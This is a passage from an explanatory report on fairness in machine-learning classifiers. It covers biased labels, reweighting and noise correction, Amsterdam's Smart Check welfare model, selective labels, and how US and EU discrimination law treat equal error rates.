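| Some of the advantaged group's negatives have positive labels | holds | usually fails | holds |
| The disadvantaged group's scores are too low | usually fails | usually fails | usually fails |

A fairness criterion remains reliable when the fault in the data does not distort the statistic it uses. Output parity does not use labels, so neither kind of wrong label affects it. Equalised odds needs both error rates to be right, so either kind can distort it. When scores are too low only for qualified people, the criterion of equal false positive rates remains reliable.

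Decisions can satisfy the criterion and still be worse than they would have been with correct data. When a lender underestimates how many people in one group repay, equal opportunity and output parity each lead it to raise the threshold for both groups, so it refuses more people in both groups who would have repaid.

Liao and Naghizadeh illustrate this with the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used, after lowering the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers. Without a fairness constraint, the lender stopped lending to Black applicants, even at fairly low levels of bias. Every constraint they tried prevented this, much as Blum and Stangl's theorem would suggest. Equal opportunity raised the thresholds less than output parity did. With a constraint on false positive rates, the true gap in those rates grew from under one percentage point to four.

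When the scores of qualified people were set too low in simulated data, the order of sensitivity changed, and equal opportunity was more sensitive to the fault than output parity. So a lender that is unsure what is wrong with its data cannot pick one criterion as the safest.

On the Adult data and a German credit dataset, constrained classifiers were sometimes more accurate than unconstrained ones when the training labels were biased. This result, obtained with real features, supports the optimistic view, although the label errors were again random.

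### Missing people or wrong labels

Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues suggest that collecting more data on the disadvantaged group, a common recommendation for making a classifier fairer, may do little if the labels are wrong. They relabelled the disadvantaged group's positives as negative in some experiments, and in others removed 20%, 80% or all of the group from the training data. The table shows how many percentage points higher the advantaged group's true positive rate was.

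| Task and groups | No change | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| Income, married and unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| Violent crime, white and other communities | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 |
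| Credit, people over 25 and younger people | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the group's positives, the gap on each of the six tasks was at least as large as when they removed the entire group. The increases on the crime and credit tasks could be due to chance. When they relabelled all the positives, the gaps ranged from 25 to 67 points, and all six increases were statistically significant.

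These results are consistent with Blum and Stangl's theorem, which treats missing people as a serious fault in the data. Ceccon and colleagues removed people regardless of their label, so the group's share of positives stayed about the same. In Blum and Stangl's model, the missing people can be mainly positives, which misleads a learning algorithm much as wrong labels do.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest that an organisation with only a little carefully labelled data on a disadvantaged group should use it for testing rather than training. This seems sensible, since a small sample of correct labels can expose errors that a large number of biased ones would hide.

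### Reweighting and correcting for noise

An organisation that knows its labels are biased can try to correct for the bias directly. The simplest way is to give some training examples more weight, as Amsterdam did with a model for checking welfare applications. In the hiring example, Group A has equal numbers of positive and negative labels, while Group B has 250 positives and 750 negatives. Blum and Stangl's method counts each of Group B's positives three times. The people in Group B whom the best classifier selects then count as 600 positives and 300 negatives, and those it rejects count as 150 positives and 450 negatives, so rejecting the whole group no longer gives the lowest weighted error.

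The weight is right only if the two groups' true base rates are equal. Reweighting can also fail when two faults offset each other. Say Group B has 1,200 members, 300 of them qualified. Assessors record 150 of the qualified people as unqualified, and 600 of the 900 unqualified people are missing from the data. The record then contains 600 people, and 25% of them have positive labels. This is the correct share, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the qualified people have negative labels, so an algorithm that minimises mistakes on this record does equally well by selecting or rejecting them. Adding an equal opportunity constraint would still produce the right classifier here.

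Wang and colleagues instead correct the penalty for each prediction, using each group's rates of wrong labels. If 30% of qualified people are labeled unqualified and 30% of unqualified people are labeled qualified, a prediction that disagrees with the recorded label counts as 1.75 mistakes and one that agrees counts as −0.75. The average penalty for selecting a qualified person is then 0.7 × (−0.75) + 0.3 × 1.75 = 0, and the average for rejecting them is 0.7 × 1.75 + 0.3 × (−0.75) = 1, the same penalties that correct labels would have given.

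They also correct the fairness constraint, but less convincingly. Their formula assumes that a classifier selects mislabelled people at the same rate as everyone else with the same recorded label. If labels are wrong at random, as in their model, a good classifier will recognise many qualified people who are labelled unqualified.

The method also needs the noise rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them by training a model on the recorded labels and looking for people whose labels contradict its confident predictions. This can find scattered mistakes but not consistent ones, which the model would learn to reproduce. Ceccon and colleagues propose another warning sign, a difference between groups in how well a model separates positives from negatives. This difference responded to wrong labels on most of their datasets but barely on the COMPAS data. They acknowledge that real differences between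 groups may be impossible to distinguish from faulty data.

The correction had mixed results. With between 15% and 55% of the Adult labels wrong, depending on sex and income, it reduced the true gap in error rates from 8.4 points to 1.4. Accuracy was 76% with or without the correction, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone. On the German credit data, which has only 1,000 records, the correction increased the gap from 2.7 points to 11.1. When Wang and colleagues applied it to the original Adult labels, without adding any mistakes, accuracy fell from 84% to 77% and the gap rose from 0.5 points to 3.5. They warn that correcting labels that were already accurate can increase inequality.

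### Modelling how the bias arose

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer describe how the bias came about using logical rules with probabilities, for example that loan officers turn down 10% of the people in poor neighbourhoods who could repay. A neural network predicts whether an applicant can repay, and the rules convert this into the chance that the record shows an approval. If the network gives someone in a poor neighbourhood an 80% chance of being able to repay, the predicted chance of a recorded approval is 72%. Training compares that figure with the actual record and adjusts the network. Afterwards, the bank can drop the rules and use the network's own predictions.

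This approach requires no choice between fairness criteria and can handle several kinds of bias at once. But the network cannot learn the 10% rate from the biased record, because different explanations fit the record equally well. An approval rate of 45% could mean that half the applicants can repay and officers refuse a tenth of them, or that 90% can repay and officers refuse half of them. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore take the rate from outside knowledge or from a small sample that has both true and recorded labels. A bank could get such a sample by lending to some people it would normally refuse.

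On simulated data with a true bias rate of 30%, the method worked best when the assumed rate was also 30%, and small errors in the assumed rate did little harm. A more realistic test used data on 856 students whose exam results were known. Researchers had primed annotators to be biased against male students and asked them to predict who would pass. When given the bias rates, the method predicted the actual results better than the other fairness methods compared, and the gap it predicted between male and female students was close to the real one.

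The other methods appeared to do better when measured against the annotators' biased labels, so a developer who had only those labels would probably have chosen the wrong method.

Simpler rules also worked better than the full set on the student data, perhaps because so few students had failed that some of the rates were hard to estimate. In a test on celebrity photographs, correcting for three sources of labelling error together helped more than correcting for any one of them, but less than using clean labels did. A developer who leaves out an important source of bias may therefore get only a partial correction.

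### Predicting something else

Sometimes the recorded label is accurate but measures the wrong thing, and the remedy is to choose a different one. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. Health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

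The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white people are more likely to seek treatment, so their care costs more than that of equally sick members of racial minorities. Obermeyer and colleagues note that cost looked like an effective proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy.

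They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they did this by swapping healthier patients above the risk threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The figure therefore comes from a simulation, not a change in practice. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that it also comes from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre.

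Requiring equal error rates on the cost label would not have solved the problem. With "expensive" as the positive label, a seriously ill patient who had received little care would count as a true negative if the algorithm did not select them. Equal true positive rates would only ensure that the algorithm found expensive patients equally often in each group. Looking for wrong labels would not have helped either, because the hospital had recorded the costs correctly.

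Black patients had more chronic illness than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues tried several other algorithms and judged them by how much they reduced this gap. Switching to a more direct measure of medical need made the predictions fairer and more accurate.

For this remedy, the hospital needs data on illness and someone who knows the field well enough to see that cost and illness differ, but it does not need an estimate of how often labels are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues recommend comparing several possible labels, with help from experts, before choosing one. The alternatives can have similar faults. For example, a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have low costs and probably few recorded diagnoses.

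## What happens to equalised error rates after deployment

A designer equalises error rates on past records, but the classifier makes decisions about new people. Its error rates may change, and the organisation using it may not notice, because it often learns the true outcome only for the people it selected. Both problems are relevant to Smart Check, a model that the city of Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications.

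### Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial check, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. The model calculates a risk score from 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and flags every application that scores above 0.56. It does not use gender, nationality or age.

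The model learned the label "investigation-worthy" from 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' biases. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training examples had positive labels, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people.

The table shows how the first version treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The first four rows are from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and the last two are derived from them. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them.

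| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Labelled investigation-worthy | 60% | 47% |
| False negative rate | 41% | 56% |

The model failed equalised odds on both error rates. Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be flagged whether or not their applications deserved it. The gap in flagging (18 points) was also larger than the gap in the labels (13 points). This is the disparity amplification that Yeom and Tschantz warn about. But flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants, so the false discovery rate suggests the opposite bias.

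The base rates of 60% and 47% are much closer to those in the training data than to those in ordinary practice. The figures therefore probably describe mostly people who had already aroused suspicion, and may be a poor guide to how the model would treat a typical applicant.

### The false positive share

The city did not try to equalise the false positive rate. It chose the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, not just by those whose applications were in order. If b is the group's base rate, then

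false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − b).

The city considered needless investigations a burden and wanted each group to bear that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as a measure too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

A model can wrongly flag the same share of each group and still have quite different false positive rates. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group at the base rates in the table, the false positive rates would have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would have been 1.3 times as likely as their Dutch counterparts to face an investigation.

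The City of Amsterdam had used the false positive rate itself to assess an earlier model, which helped staff prioritise reports of illegal holiday rentals, and had accepted a ratio between groups of 0.8 to 1.25. Smart Check could therefore have fully met the standard set for it and still failed the one used for the holiday rental model.

The two measures are much closer when few people have positive labels. With base rates of 10% and 5%, if the shares were equal, the false positive rates would differ by only about 6%. The share is also easier to measure, because the city only has to check the applications it flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, it also needs to know how many of the others were in order.

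### Reweighting and reversal

The first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. By contrast, caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The city tried to correct only the bias by nationality, by reweighting the training data. In the standard version of this method, a person's weight is the number of people who would share their group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose 600 of 1,000 non-Western applicants and 400 of 1,000 Western applicants have positive labels. Each group would have 500 if group and label were unrelated, so each non-Western positive gets a weight of 0.83 and each Western positive 1.25. The weights are swapped for negatives, with 1.25 for non-Western applicants and 0.83 for Western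 ones, which makes the weighted base rate 50% in both groups.

Reweighting weakens the link between nationality and the label but does not directly constrain the false positive share, so the city had to retrain the model and check the shares. They were then almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model seemed better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates had grown substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, had also grown substantially.

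The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, but *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, gives April to July. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate.

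In late November 2023, the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. Screening went back to the caseworkers. The city had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals but had not corrected it.

### What could have caused the reversal

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many applicants because its threshold was too low, since it had learned from data in which positive labels were far more common than among ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations.

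It would not necessarily have removed the new bias, whose cause is much less clear. The pilot differed from the earlier test in several ways. The model had been retrained, the applicants were different people, and investigations now had consequences for them. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or investigators may have applied the subjective label differently. The pilot's pattern matched the caseworkers', but this may be a coincidence. As the City of Amsterdam acknowledged about its holiday rental model, an analysis of outcomes alone cannot pinpoint the cause of a bias.

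Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. The 3.3-point gap would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so it would not be statistically significant. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model did not exactly match the published ones, although the conclusions were the same.

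A better test would run both versions of the model on the same new applications. Investigators would then check everyone flagged by either version, without knowing which version had flagged them. If only the reweighted version wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants, the new weights would be the likely cause. If both did, the more likely cause would be the applicants or the labels.

### Whether closing one gap must open another

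The impossibility theorems show that when base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot meet certain combinations of criteria exactly. They do not prevent several gaps from narrowing together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it calls the growing gap in false discovery rates "mathematically guaranteed" and argues that, in such cases, reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

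The first version of Smart Check is a counterexample, because a perfect model would have narrowed all three gaps. The gaps in false positive rates and false discovery rates would have disappeared, and the gap in flagging rates would have fallen from 18 points to 13 points, which was the gap in base rates.

Even without better predictions, the city could have narrowed most of the gaps by removing a randomly chosen quarter of its flags on non-Dutch applicants. The table shows each gap in percentage points, as the non-Dutch figure minus the Dutch figure.

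| | First version | A quarter of non-Dutch flags dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 5.2 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| False negative rate | −14.8 | 0.0 |
| Wrong among those flagged | −6.3 | −6.3 |

Dropping flags at random shrinks three of the gaps and leaves the fourth unchanged, since the proportion of flags that are correct stays the same. It would be a poor policy because it treats people differently by nationality and misses more applications with real problems, but it shows that the tradeoff is not mathematically necessary.

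The tradeoff is still common in practice. If the city had raised the threshold for non-Dutch applicants, it would mostly have dropped the least reliable flags. The remaining flags would have been right more often, and the gap in false discovery rates would have grown. Reweighting may have had a similar effect by lowering these applicants' scores. To narrow that gap as well, the city would probably have needed better information about Dutch applicants, whose flags were less reliable.

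### When only the base rates change

Equal error rates can persist through some population changes that cause other fairness criteria to fail. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case where the base rate changes, possibly by a different amount in each group, but the distribution of features within each group and label stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common in one group while its symptoms stay the same.

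A fixed classifier's decision depends only on a person's features and perhaps their group. If the features of healthy people in Group 2, for example, have the same distribution as before, the classifier gives positive predictions to the same share of them. When this is true for every group and outcome, each group's true and false positive rates stay the same, as does any gap between groups, so a classifier that satisfied equalised odds before still does.

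Selection rates do change, because they depend on the base rate. Suppose that, in the earlier lender example, the share of Group 2 who would repay falls from 30% to 20% while Group 1's share stays the same.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 before | Group 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% | 32% |
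| Share of loans repaid | 86% | 63% | 50% |

The lender still satisfies equalised odds, but the gap in selection rates has grown from 18 to 24 points, and the gap in the share of loans repaid from 23 to 36. A lender that had started with output parity would usually lose it. Asiaee and Aryan prove that an informative classifier keeps output parity only if

(TPR − FPR) × change in base rate

is the same for both groups, which would be a coincidence.

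In the simulation, the gap in error rates stayed at about 3 percentage points however much the base rates changed, while the gap in selection rates rose from near zero to over 20 points. The simulation kept the distribution of features the same among people with each label, so it confirms the mathematics but does not show how often real populations change in this way.

If they do, an organisation can estimate the new base rate before it has any new labels, by rearranging the formula for the selection rate:

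b = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For Group 2 after the change, this is (32 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 20%. But the estimate uses the old error rates, so it cannot show whether they have changed.

Asiaee and Aryan include credit risk among their examples, but a recession may not fit their condition. If people with good credit histories lose their jobs and default, the typical defaulter will have a better score than before, and the lender will approve a larger share of defaulters. If this happens more in one group, the false positive rates will no longer be equal. Their result can also fail if applicants learn which answers improve their scores, or if an organisation starts to record a feature differently.

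Equalised odds can fail after deployment when the mix of features in a group changes, even if the risk for people with given features stays the same. In the earlier court example, the extra arrests for minor offences lowered Group 1's false positive rate as well as its base rate. The scores remained calibrated because the risk for people with given features had not changed.

The result can also fail to hold if the meaning of the label changes, for example because new investigators have a different idea of what is worth investigating. Retraining the model or moving its threshold can have the same effect, because the theorem is about a fixed classifier. A change in the relative size of the groups does not affect either group's error rates.

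A change in base rates alone would not easily explain what happened in Amsterdam. If the reweighted model had equal false positive shares at base rates of 60% and 47%, its false positive rate must have been higher for non-Dutch applicants. Few ordinary applicants are likely to be investigation-worthy, so among them the share is nearly the same as the rate. The model should then have wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch than Dutch applicants in the pilot, but it wrongly flagged a smaller share.

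The features of people with each label had probably changed too. In the training data, a negative label meant that investigators had looked into someone and found nothing. Most applicants with nothing wrong would never have aroused suspicion, so their features may be quite different. Error rates measured on past investigations may therefore not hold for all applicants, even if no group's circumstances have changed.

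### Mistakes nobody observes

An organisation could detect changes in error rates by measuring them again after deployment, but it often cannot observe all the outcomes. A bank, for example, never learns whether the people it refused loans would have repaid. Labels are called selective when the decision determines which outcomes are observed.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that an auditor who uses only the people with observed outcomes will always find equal opportunity satisfied. The bank in the earlier example had true positive rates of 80% in Group A and 48% in Group B, but an auditor would have repayment records only for people who got loans. Those records include 400 reliable borrowers in Group A and 240 in Group B. Since all of them got loans, the measured true positive rate is 100% in both groups, and it would be 100% however many reliable people the bank had refused.

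The false positive rate has the same problem. Everyone in the records who defaulted had received a loan, so the measured rate is 100% in both groups, and the bank appears to satisfy equalised odds. The auditor can still measure selection rates, false discovery rates and false positive shares, because none of these requires the outcomes of people the bank refused.

The same paper tests the consequences in a simulated lending market where applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10. A borrower's score rises by one after repayment and falls by one after default, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. The table shows the results for lending policies trained to maximise profit, most of them with a fairness requirement. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money.

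| Lending policy | True gap in true positive rates | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 38 points | 625 |
| Three fairness methods, judged on borrowers only | 30 to 41 points | 627 to 630 |
| Fairness method that knows every outcome | 5 points | 157 |
| SELLF, the paper's method | 3 points | 246 |

The three fairness methods that used only borrowers' outcomes did about as badly as the policy with no fairness requirement, because the gap did not show up in those outcomes. SELLF uses a second model, trained mainly on borrowers who resemble refused applicants, to predict whether those applicants would have repaid. It also discourages the lender from separating accepted and refused applicants too sharply. The lender therefore makes some risky loans, partly to learn about people it would otherwise refuse. SELLF nearly closed the gap but reduced profit by about 60%.

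SELLF's guarantee holds only if every kind of applicant the lender might refuse has had some chance of a loan. A version that always refused the least promising applicants still had a gap of only 5 points. In a simulation of school admissions, which used a different measure of fairness, no method reached the target of 5 points, and SELLF's gap was 12. All these results depend on simple assumptions about how people respond to decisions.

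In Amsterdam, a positive prediction led to an investigation, so the outcomes of applicants the model did not flag went largely unseen. According to the Algorithm Register, ordinary benefits staff handled these applications and could still refer one to the investigators. A missed case would therefore be found only if a staff member became suspicious. Accounts differ on how closely anyone checked the applications. Lighthouse Reports describes the model as fully replacing the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

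Missing outcomes distort the false negative rate much more than the false positive rate. Suppose the model flags 150 of 1,000 applicants, 50 correctly and 100 wrongly, and nobody checks the other 850. If the city counts all 850 as negatives, it will measure a false positive rate of 10.5% (100 of 950) and a false negative rate of zero. If 40 of them should have been investigated, the correct rates are 11.0% (100 of 910) and 44% (40 of 90). The city can therefore estimate its false positive rate well, but it learns almost nothing about how many cases it misses or which group they are in.

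The remedy is to check a random sample of the applications that the model did not flag. This would mean scrutinising some people without reason to suspect them, which the city wanted to avoid, but the checks need not affect their benefits. When the city tested the first version of the model, investigators re-examined flagged applications without consequences for the applicants, and they could do the same for unflagged ones.

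Comparing false negative rates between two groups would require a large random sample of unflagged applications. An advisory council that included welfare recipients put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. If the share among unflagged applications were similar, a sample of 500 would contain about 15 fraudulent ones, too few for a reliable comparison.

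## What equal error rates show in discrimination law

Neither US nor EU discrimination law treats equal error rates as the test of whether a decision rule is lawful. A claim usually starts from unequal outcomes, which selection rates can show. Error rates become relevant later, when the organisation using the rule tries to justify those outcomes.

### Disparate impact in the United States

The US doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately kept out Black workers. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

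A claim now has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the government on law:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
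3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

In the earlier hiring example, the classifier selected 80% of the people recorded as qualified and 20% of the others in both groups. It therefore satisfied equalised odds, but it selected 50% of Group A and 38% of Group B. A rejected applicant from Group B could rely on those selection rates at the first step without knowing who was recorded as qualified. The employer could not rebut them by pointing to its equal error rates, because the applicant has to show a difference in outcomes rather than in errors.

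The worker must also show that the classifier caused the gap. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs at an Alaskan salmon company, and white workers held most of the others. The Supreme Court ruled that this imbalance was not enough, since workers must identify the specific practice that caused it. If an employer uses a classifier to choose whom to interview, the useful figures are the selection rates at that stage, not the make-up of the final workforce.

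Error rates can help the employer at the second step, because a screen that selects good workers more often than bad ones is probably job-related. Under the EEOC's 1978 guidelines, an employer can support a screen with evidence of criterion-related validity, meaning data showing that it predicts important elements of work behaviour. A true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% are good evidence of this if the label records performance on the job. If the label records assessors' opinions of the applicants, the same rates show only that the classifier reproduces those opinions.

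Comparing the rates between groups can also help the worker. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants in Group A and 300 of 1,000 in Group B are qualified, and the labels are accurate. A different classifier selects 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in Group A, but 35% of both in Group B. It does no better than random selection in Group B, so the employer would find it hard to call the screen job-related for those applicants. The combined rates don't show this problem. Across both groups, the classifier selects 63% of qualified applicants and 29% of unqualified ones, which makes it look useful.

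### An alternative with unequal errors

At the third step, the worker needs selection rates to show that the alternative has less impact, and error rates to show that it works as well as the employer's original classifier. The table compares that classifier with a work-sample test, again with accurate labels and 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Classifier, Group A | Classifier, Group B | Work sample, Group A | Work sample, Group B |
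|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 400 | 240 | 380 | 260 |
| Unqualified people selected | 100 | 140 | 80 | 160 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 46% | 42% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 76% | 87% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 16% | 23% |

Both methods select 640 qualified and 240 unqualified people, so the employer does equally well with either. The work sample raises the ratio of selection rates from 76% to 91%, so it is a good candidate for the less discriminatory alternative if it costs no more. Unlike the classifier, however, it fails equalised odds. An employer that treated equal error rates as its legal standard could therefore keep a practice that a court would tell it to replace.

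### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law separates direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that direct discrimination resembles disparate treatment but does not require discriminatory intent. An organisation can justify direct discrimination only in a few exceptional cases. It can justify indirect discrimination much more widely, by showing that the rule has a legitimate aim and passes the proportionality test, which requires the rule to be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim.

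The Court of Justice of the EU introduced the concept of indirect discrimination in *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, a case about a company that offered a pension scheme only to full-time workers. If far more women than men worked part-time, the rule disadvantaged women, and the company had to show that reasons unrelated to sex explained the rule.

The claimant first presents enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination, and the burden of proof then shifts to the organisation. Statistics can supply this evidence, but EU law does not require them. According to *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021), some of the statistical tests that courts use amount to output parity. Under one version, a group's share of the positive decisions should equal its share of the negative ones. With the employer's original classifier, Group B gets 43% of the positive decisions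 (380 of 880) and 55% of the negative ones (620 of 1,120). Courts do not expect exact equality. They consider the size of the gap, the number of people affected and the harm to each person.

As in the United States, error rates matter mainly for the justification. A classifier that predicts badly is not an appropriate means to any aim that depends on prediction. If another classifier makes no more mistakes and has a smaller gap in selection rates, the first is hard to defend as necessary. Wachter and colleagues illustrate the test by quoting guidance from the UK's equality regulator, which states that saving money by discriminating is not a legitimate aim.

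The EU directives cover age, disability, religion and sexual orientation in employment, but for access to goods and services they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. The mortgage lender in the earlier example of young and experienced workers could therefore have any gap in its rates between age groups without breaching the directives, though national law may be stricter.

Claims based on a combination of characteristics are also difficult. In *Parris*, the Court found no combined discrimination by age and sexual orientation where the claimant could not prove discrimination on either ground alone. A claim about a face-matching system that made most of its mistakes about Black women might therefore fail if the average error rates by race and by sex looked acceptable.

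### Metrics that accept the labels

An organisation's choice of fairness metric can affect how well it can justify a disparity. Wachter and colleagues call a metric "bias preserving" if a classifier that copies its labels perfectly always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" if such a classifier can fail it. Equalised odds is bias preserving, as the earlier example of copying a biased record showed. Output parity is bias transforming because a perfect copy fails it whenever the recorded base rates differ between groups.

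They count 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review as bias preserving, although two of these qualify only when perfect prediction is possible without the protected attribute. The 13 include equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration. A perfect copy of the labels satisfies both calibration and equalised odds, although the impossibility theorems might suggest that the two express opposite ideas of fairness. On this view, choosing between them only decides how to distribute the mistakes of an imperfect classifier.

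The legal argument rests on a similarity between equalised odds and another metric, conditional output parity. A lender satisfies conditional output parity based on salary if it approves the same share of Black and white applicants among high earners, and the same share among low earners. Any gap in overall approval rates then comes from differences in salary, and the lender has to justify relying on salary. Equalised odds has the same form, with the label in place of salary, so a lender that relies on equalised odds is in effect claiming that the label is a legitimate reason to treat people differently.

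That claim is plausible when the label is whether a borrower repaid, but circular when the label is whether a previous manager hired someone, because the employer would be using past decisions to justify repeating them. Even a seemingly objective label can have this problem. Wachter and colleagues mention passing a probation period, which may depend on how hostile the workplace was, and which the employer can observe only for people it hired.

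They conclude that an organisation should be ready to justify a bias-preserving metric wherever discrimination or a significant unjustified disparity is already known. In their view, using one in such cases gives a claimant evidence of prima facie discrimination and shifts the burden of proof. They still accept such a metric when the organisation knows the ground truth exactly, as when a search shows whether a person is armed, or when it has already justified the disparity in the labels.

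The argument about the burden of proof seems slightly too strong. The decisions, rather than the choice of metric, put a group at a disadvantage, so a claimant would still need evidence about those decisions. An organisation could use equalised odds and have no gap in selection rates. The choice of metric seems more damaging at the justification stage, where an organisation that knew its labels reflected discrimination would struggle to defend reproducing them as an appropriate means.

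England's 2020 school grades illustrate the difference between a fault in an algorithm and one in the data. The pandemic had stopped students from sitting their exams, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that adjusted grades to match each school's past results. Strong students at historically weak schools got lower marks than they deserved, and ethnic minority students were disproportionately affected. After a public outcry, the marks were raised in line with teachers' predictions. Wachter and colleagues argue that this corrected the technical fault but not the unequal schooling behind the past results. Comparing error rates across groups could at best have detected the technical fault, and only if somebody had known what marks the students would have earned in the exams.

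### What the classification leaves open

The name "bias preserving" can mislead, because a metric of this kind allows bias to persist but does not always preserve it. McNamara's theorem implies that when an imperfect classifier satisfies equalised odds, the gap between groups is usually smaller in its predictions than in the labels. Under Blum and Stangl's conditions, enforcing equal opportunity can even undo the bias.

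A bias-transforming metric is not automatically the right choice either. Wachter and colleagues warn that forcing equal approval rates could lead a bank to lend to people who cannot repay, often because of low wages that reflect discrimination. More bankruptcies in a disadvantaged group would make the inequality worse. They also acknowledge that developers may choose the conditions in conditional output parity to suit themselves. They propose publishing the choice with summary statistics so that regulators and the people affected can challenge it.

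Weerts and colleagues are more doubtful that a metric can settle a legal question. A developer who asks what value would make a system lawful will usually get some form of "it depends". Discrimination law compares people in similar situations, and somebody has to decide what makes two people similar. Equalised odds compares people with the same label, while output parity compares whole groups. Weerts and colleagues argue that computer scientists and judges both tend to leave such assumptions implicit. The choice matters in their example of an employer that bases a new recruit's pay on their previous salary. This treats people with the same previous salary alike, but it may discriminate indirectly against women because it carries the existing pay gap forward.

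### Separate thresholds

Some ways of equalising error rates carry legal risk. In the United States, setting a separate threshold for each race or sex is disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring classifier's score probably counts as such a test. Post-processing by race or sex is therefore very risky for a US employer, even if the classifier scores one group too low and a lower cutoff would only correct the error.

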